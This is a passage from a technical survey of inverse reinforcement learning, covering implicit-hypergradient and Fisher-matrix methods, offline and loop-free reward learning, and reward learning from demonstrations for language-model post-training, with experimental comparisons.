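BC-IRL differentiates through a single policy update, which gives a weak signal when the learner rarely takes the expert's action. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy almost to completion and then use implicit differentiation.

Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters, and let $L_{\text{in}}(\omega,\theta)$ be the inner loss, which is minus the expected reward and entropy. At the inner optimum $\omega^*$, its gradient with respect to $\omega$ is zero. This must stay true when $\theta$ changes slightly, so

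$$H\,\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta} + M = 0, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{in}}}{\partial\omega^2}, \quad M = \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{in}}}{\partial\omega\,\partial\theta}.$$

Solving for $d\omega^*/d\theta$ and applying the chain rule to the outer loss $L$ gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\omega L.$$

The matrix $M$ measures how a change in the reward changes the gradient of the inner loss with respect to the policy's parameters, and the Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the inner loss in those parameters. The Hessian requires the most computation because second derivatives of a reinforcement-learning loss are difficult to compute from samples.

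Sevriukov and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\omega}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t)^\top\Big].$$

At the inner optimum, the curvature of the inner loss is $H=\alpha F$, because a policy's shortfall in reward plus entropy is $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from the soft-optimal policy in the states it visits. For a small parameter change $d$ from the optimum, the divergence in each state is about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top F_s d$, where $F_s$ is that state's Fisher matrix. Changes in which states the policy visits affect only higher-order terms in $d$.

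This argument requires only that the policy network can represent the soft-optimal policy. The proof by Sevriukov and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that the policy's trajectories exactly follow the 2008 maximum-entropy model, which is generally impossible when outcomes are random.

The earlier two-action example shows the effect of the inverse. If the learner chooses the expert's action with probability $p$ and has one parameter, the difference between the actions' log-probabilities, then $F = p(1-p)$. Raising the reward for the expert's action by one unit also produces a push of size $p(1-p)$. Dividing this push by $F$ cancels the factor that made the one-step signal so weak. With $\alpha=1$, the reward update is $1-p$, the same as the maximum-entropy update.

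More generally, if the policy network can represent the soft-optimal policy for every nearby reward, the implicit hypergradient equals the difference that ML-IRL computes in step 4, up to the scale set by $\alpha$. The Fisher matrix is thus exact under the same conditions as ML-IRL's simpler formula. The two formulas can differ when the inner loop hasn't finished or the policy network is too restricted, but then neither is guaranteed to be correct.

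Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid the inverse by using the formula for the soft-optimal policy directly. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(W(s,a)-U(s)\big),$$

where $W(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of $\nabla r_\theta$ after taking $a$ in $s$, and $U(s)$ is its average over the policy's actions. This closely resembles the derivative that Neu and Szepesvári computed in 2007, except that the later actions come from the soft-optimal policy. One can learn $W$ in the same way as a Q-function, treating the reward's derivative as the reward. Saxena and colleagues prove that for problems of this type, including learning rewards from human preferences, the number of samples grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$ for a target error of $\epsilon$,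 an improvement on the previous best of $1/\epsilon^3$.

### Damping and sketching

An estimated Fisher matrix can be very inaccurate in directions that the samples barely cover. In the two-action example with $p=0.01$, $F$ is about $0.0099$. If a batch does not include the expert's action, the estimate of $F$ is $p^2=0.0001$, and the update to the other action's reward is about 99 instead of 0.99.

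Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\alpha F$ before solving the equations. With $\lambda=0.01$, the update from the bad batch shrinks to about 0.98. But if the estimate of $F$ had been exact, the same damping would have cut the update to 0.49. Very heavy damping makes $F$ irrelevant, and the signal for rare actions becomes weak again.

When Sevriukov and colleagues increased $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 100 in tenfold steps, the final outer losses were 533, 206, 428, 185, 502 and 699. They describe a trade-off between stability and accuracy, which fits the two highest losses being at the extremes. But the loss at 0.1 was more than twice the loss at 0.01 or 1, so the best value would be hard to guess in advance.

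Memory is another problem, because a policy with 10,000 parameters has a Fisher matrix with 100 million entries. Sevriukov and colleagues therefore process the policy gradients one at a time and keep a sketch, a small matrix that preserves the most important directions. For the same policy, a sketch with 64 rows would have 640,000 entries. Sketches with 32 to 256 rows all reached a lower outer loss than the full matrix, and 64 rows worked best. The sketch with 256 rows ran more slowly than the full matrix.

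### A better action fit with a worse ranking

Sevriukov and colleagues gave ML-IRL and the two Fisher methods 24 hours each on two tasks, then trained a new policy on each learned reward. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The other task, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), has continuous actions, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The action loss below is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the new policy. The rank correlation measures how well the learned reward orders trajectories by their true return.

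| Task | Method | Action loss | True return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | ML-IRL | 331 | 500 | 0.892 |
| | Full Fisher matrix | 282 | 500 | 0.901 |
| | Sketched Fisher matrix | 183 | 500 | 0.870 |
| LQR | ML-IRL | 248 | −25.4 | 0.908 |
| | Full Fisher matrix | 285 | −36.8 | 0.953 |
| | Sketched Fisher matrix | 252 | −28.6 | 0.972 |

On CartPole, every method matched the expert's return of 500, even though their action losses differed by almost a factor of two. Many sequences of moves keep the pole up, so a policy doesn't have to copy the expert's. On LQR, methods with lower action loss earned higher returns, and ML-IRL came closest to the expert's $-23.2$. All three methods did far better than a random policy, which scored about $-10{,}800$.

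On both tasks, the method with the lowest action loss also had the lowest rank correlation. The CartPole correlations are close together, and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the measures can diverge because potential shaping can change the order of runs that start in different states without changing the policy. A reward can therefore have a low action loss and train a good policy even if it ranks trajectories imperfectly.

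The experiment also does not show whether the Fisher matrix itself helped. The Fisher methods made far fewer reward updates than ML-IRL, but they trained the policy much more fully before each one. Testing ML-IRL's simple difference with an equally well-trained policy would separate the two effects.

### Learning a reward without training a policy

Some methods learn the reward without training a policy along the way. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns from recorded data alone, alternating between fitting a Q-function to the current reward and updating the reward. Its policy is the softmax of the Q-function, which makes action matching difficult. While the Q-function is fixed, the likelihood of the expert's actions doesn't depend on the reward's parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero.

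Park therefore replaces the likelihood with a regression that fits $r_\theta(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, where $V$ is the log-sum-exp of $Q$. If the Q-function exactly satisfied the soft Bellman equation, this target would on average be the current reward, and nothing would change. The learning signal comes from a penalty in the Q-function's training:

$$\log\sum_b\exp Q(s,b) - Q(s,a).$$

The penalty in BiCQL-ML's inner loop is meant to keep the values of unrecorded actions low, but it also equals the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action. The inner loop therefore includes the action-matching objective, and the outer loop transfers its effect to the reward. With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML outperformed behavioral cloning and two other imitation methods on three of four simulated tasks.

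*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation. Its method, LFIRL, first clones the expert with a diffusion model, which learns the score, the slope of the log-probability as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert, $\alpha\log\pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $V$ doesn't depend on the action, so the score multiplied by $\alpha$ is the slope of $Q$. LFIRL fits a Q-function with this slope, estimates $V$ from that Q-function, and computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

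The slopes determine $Q$ only up to an offset $b(s)$ in each state. Adding this offset to both $Q$ and $V$ changes the reward by $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$, which is potential shaping. LFIRL sets the offset to keep the squared rewards small and make the value zero where a task ends. This convention is reasonable, but we can't confirm from the demonstrations that it gives the true reward.

Across six maze and manipulation tasks, LFIRL's rewards had an average linear correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell with fewer demonstrations. The method still depends on a cloned policy, whose scores are least reliable far from the expert's data.

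### Memory, environment steps and tuning

Most of these studies used ML-IRL as a baseline, which makes a rough comparison of costs possible.

| Method | Work for each reward update | New environment steps while learning the reward | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRO | Several policy and reward steps | Yes | 96–178 seconds per round, against 93–166 for ML-IRL |
| TRIRL | One restricted policy update and a reward correction | Yes | 7.6 GB of graphics memory, against 1.1 GB for GAIL |
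| Sketched Fisher matrix | A nearly finished inner loop and a set of linear equations | Yes | 2.2 times ML-IRL's time per update on CartPole, 19–25 times on LQR |
| BiCQL-ML | Several Q-function updates | None | Not given |
| LFIRL | No repeated updates between reward and policy | None | 7 to 23 times less total time than ML-IRL |

On LQR, an update took about 1,000 seconds with a 32-row sketch and 1,040 with the full Fisher matrix. Training the policy probably takes most of that time. Memory use on LQR was 725 MB with 32 rows, 930 MB with the full matrix and 780 MB for ML-IRL, but it varied by 100 MB or more between runs. Larger policies would benefit more from sketching.

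TRIRL's memory use depends mainly on how many classifiers it keeps. On the ant task, it needed 0.9 GB with one classifier and 2.5 GB with 100, and it still beat GAIL when it kept only one or two. Training takes about 30 million environment steps for the ant and 300 million for simulated models of real robots. On a graphics card running many simulations in parallel, a million steps of the ant task took about 82 seconds, so the run lasted around 40 minutes, but a physical robot would take far too long to collect that much experience.

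BiCQL-ML and LFIRL are better suited to cases where practice is expensive or dangerous, but using their rewards still requires training a policy on them. LFIRL also needs recorded trajectories from a second, simpler policy.

PIRO's results changed little when the target for reward changes varied between 0.1 and 1. On the ant task, TRIRL's average score stayed between 0.95 and 1.02 as $\varepsilon$ went from 0.01 to 0.99. However, Diwan and colleagues warn that TRIRL could fail to converge if the limit on policy changes is too loose, and take prohibitively long if the limit is too strict.

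## Rewards learned from demonstrations in language models, 2024–2026

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process without a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The dynamics append the token to the text, so if the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is".

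The demonstrations are prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by stronger models. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of each token in these answers, given the text before it, so it is behavioural cloning.

Text generation has deterministic dynamics, so maximum entropy and action likelihood are the same objective, even with a single demonstration, provided that the inner loop finishes and there is no discounting. The dynamics are also known, so a model can practise without a robot or a simulator. But practice may help less than it does for the robot arm, because the model can correct a mistake in later text but can't delete it.

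### When a learned reward only reproduces fine-tuning

The inner loop for a language model usually replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is normally the model as it was before training. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}.$$

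If the reward can be any function, the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes any chosen policy $\pi$ optimal, much like the log-policy reward for the robot arm. Searching for the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most likely is then the same as searching over policies directly, as fine-tuning does.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li et al., 2024) gives an example in which fine-tuning and reward learning produce different policies. A prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the only demonstration is the third answer. Fine-tuning raises the third answer's probability to 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the reward-based policy raises it only to $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58% for $R=\beta$ and 99% for $R=5\beta$. Without this limit on the reward, the policy would copy the data completely,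 as fine-tuning does.

Sampling answers from the model doesn't necessarily change the objective either. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, trains a model to favour the demonstrations over its own answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that if the loss is linear in the difference between the two log-probabilities, SPIN has the same expected gradient as fine-tuning. The contribution of the model's own answers averages to zero:

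$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With this loss, the samples add noise and computation but no information. A method has a different target from fine-tuning only if it restricts the reward, penalises it, or uses a different loss.

### Penalising large rewards

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

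$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The objective comes from IQ-Learn, which matches the expert's occupancy measure. The first term is the action likelihood. The soft Bellman equation makes the expression in the large brackets equal to the token's reward, so the penalty discourages large rewards, positive or negative, on the demonstrated tokens. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. The value $V$ is computed from the language model's logits, whose overall level in each state does not affect ordinary fine-tuning.

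Suppose an answer ends with one of two tokens, the experts choose the first 90% of the time, and the value afterwards is zero. The two rewards can both be zero only if the policy gives the tokens equal probability, so the penalty moves the probabilities closer together. The best policy picks the first token 87% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$ and 78% at $\lambda=0.5$. In this example, the penalty makes the output more varied but less faithful to the experts' choices.

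Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the loss on summarisation, school mathematics and translation, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. Compared with fine-tuning, they found small improvements in task performance and larger ones in the diversity of the answers. On small subsets of a news-summary dataset, fine-tuning overfitted badly, but training with the penalised loss avoided this. GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model, and they found it very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2.

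The penalised loss can be computed from the recorded answers alone. On the largest T5 model, an update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for fine-tuning, and generating a batch of answers would have added 1.82 seconds. Adding the model's own answers to the training data made its answers considerably more diverse but barely improved accuracy on the mathematics task.

These extra answers did help with learning a reward. With some of them in the training data, the total learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, 0.43 with a standard measure of translation quality, and 0.17 with correctness in mathematics. With $\lambda=0$, the correlations were between $-0.05$ and 0.04. That baseline is weak because the fine-tuning loss doesn't determine $V$, so the reward computed from it contains arbitrary potential shaping.

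### Comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers

Li and colleagues apply ML-IRL's action-likelihood objective and alternating updates to language models, using the penalised inner loop above. If the set of model answers is fixed, however, the gap between the rewards of the demonstrated answers and the model's answers can grow without limit. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), Zeng, Viano and colleagues therefore recommend a bounded alternative, such as maximising $\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)$, where $\tilde y$ is the model's answer and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

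This changes the objective. With unlimited data and a flexible reward, the new loss is lowest when $r=\log(\pi_E/\pi)$, up to a constant for each prompt, where $\pi$ is the model that produced the answers. The reward is now a classifier's output, as in GAIL and AIRL. If the reference model produced the answers, training a policy on this reward gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

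At $\beta=1$ the new policy is exactly the expert's policy, which is also the target of fine-tuning. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the differences between the expert and the reference model. If experts end 60% of their answers with a summary and the reference model ends 50% that way, the new policy does so 69% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 98% at $\beta=0.1$. People may prefer the exaggerated answers, but a higher quality score would then come from imitating the expert less closely.

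Li and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, they used 10,000 demonstrated answers to train a separate reward model with 1 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. To save computation, they fitted the reward once to the whole dataset and then trained the policy, instead of alternating between the two. The policy scored higher than a fine-tuned one, but they scored the answers with the same reward model they had used to select the demonstrations.

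The second version uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and has no separate reward model. SPIN is the special case that generates new answers least often. Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and reported its average score on six standard benchmarks.

| Passes through the data | Rounds of generating answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 59.48 |
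| 2 | 1 (SPIN) | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN) | 61.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 60.25 |

Every version improved on the starting model, but generating answers more often had no consistent benefit. The table also omits further ordinary fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues expected to harm the model. They did include that baseline for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, where it scored 37.27 and the best alternative scored 37.69.

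Zeng, Viano and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared SPIN with training on a separately learned reward. Their starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. One round of SPIN raised the score to 6.16, but a second lowered it to 3.29. With the separate reward, the scores after the two rounds were 6.33 and 6.60. The separate reward may have made repeated training more stable, although SPIN's second round had improved the model in Li and colleagues' experiments.

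### Maximum likelihood as a bilevel problem

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-loop structure to prediction in general. The outer loop chooses a reward to maximise the likelihood of the data, and the inner loop trains a model by policy gradients on that reward plus $\lambda$ times the model's entropy. The reward, $r(\hat y,y)$, compares a prediction $\hat y$ with the recorded answer $y$.

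The problem has an exact solution for normally distributed data. In one dimension, let the reward be $-u(\hat y-y)^2$ and let the data have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean. The inner loop produces a policy with the correct mean and a variance of $\lambda/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when this variance equals $\sigma^2$, so the best reward has $u=\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, which penalizes errors less when the data are noisier.

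Maximum likelihood would find the same model directly, so any benefit must come from the path that training takes or from assumptions that fail in practice. Unlike the others, this reward can't score an answer to a new prompt unless someone already knows the correct answer.

Benechehab and colleagues left tests on language models for future work. On two tabular classification tasks, a reward based on the formula gave accuracies of 82.0% and 52.4%, compared with 79.8% and 48.6% for maximum likelihood. They also predicted the next state of a simulated running robot, using a reward learned by implicit differentiation. The squared error fell by half or more on three datasets, but the likelihood was much worse than with direct training, even though likelihood was the outer objective. The restricted form of the reward may be one reason.

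*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents a single-loop solver that works with other smooth outer objectives, but its language-model test uses preferences instead of demonstrations.

### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues ask why learning a reward model first would help, since the reward model can only lose information from the original data and the answers the language model generates contain no new human judgements. They prove that training on a learned reward gives the same policy as direct maximum likelihood if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of functions and the optimisation is exact.

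One set of experiments used preference data, in which each example is a pair of answers with one marked as better. Researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts using two methods. The first trained the policy directly on the pairs. The second used the same pairs to train a reward model, ranked 25 new summaries per post with it, and trained the policy on the best and worst. The second method performed better, even though both used the same optimiser, settings and starting model. Adding more prompts barely changed the result, and the advantage persisted when the preference data came from a narrower source.

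They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy must specify which way to turn in every cell. If training tends to find simple functions first, a few examples may be enough to learn the reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This also explains why the log-policy reward is no easier to learn than the policy, since it is just as complicated.

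If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where the reward model improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In a second test, they scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written one, and the reward model didn't help. This test is less convincing because a reward model has no access to the human-written summary for a new post, so its scores may have been poor.

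They argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, as Ng and Russell suggested in 2000. If so, learning a reward should help most when the reward is simple and demonstrations are scarce, and the advantage should shrink as more demonstrations make the right policy clear.

### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, come close to testing this prediction. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers, so it has only 44 weights and a constant. The reward is the classifier's log-probability that an answer is a demonstration. The objective is adversarial, like GAIL's,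 but the reward is very restricted.

A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained on demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 for adults and children. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, excluding ties. "Ratings only" means the reward was the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with nothing learned from the demonstrations at that stage.

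| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Ratings only | 72.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then ratings only | 73.8% | – |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly. With 4,000, fine-tuning did better. This is the pattern expected from Swamy and colleagues' argument, but PARED also used ratings from a much larger model, which fine-tuning did not. Without fine-tuning first, those ratings alone did as well as PARED, so the demonstrations may have added little. After fine-tuning, training on the ratings alone lowered the win rate, and the learned reward did clearly better. The evidence here therefore best supports learning a reward after fine-tuning, not in place of it.

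Other recent methods keep the adversarial objective without restricting the reward to a few named features. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes RARO, a 2025 method that learns from demonstrations alone and trains a single model both to write answers and to distinguish them from the expert's. Maximum entropy is also still used as a baseline. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fits a maximum-entropy model to arithmetic solutions from imperfect demonstrators, with a separate temperature for each demonstrator, and compares it with a method that looks for rewards consistent with all the demonstrators.
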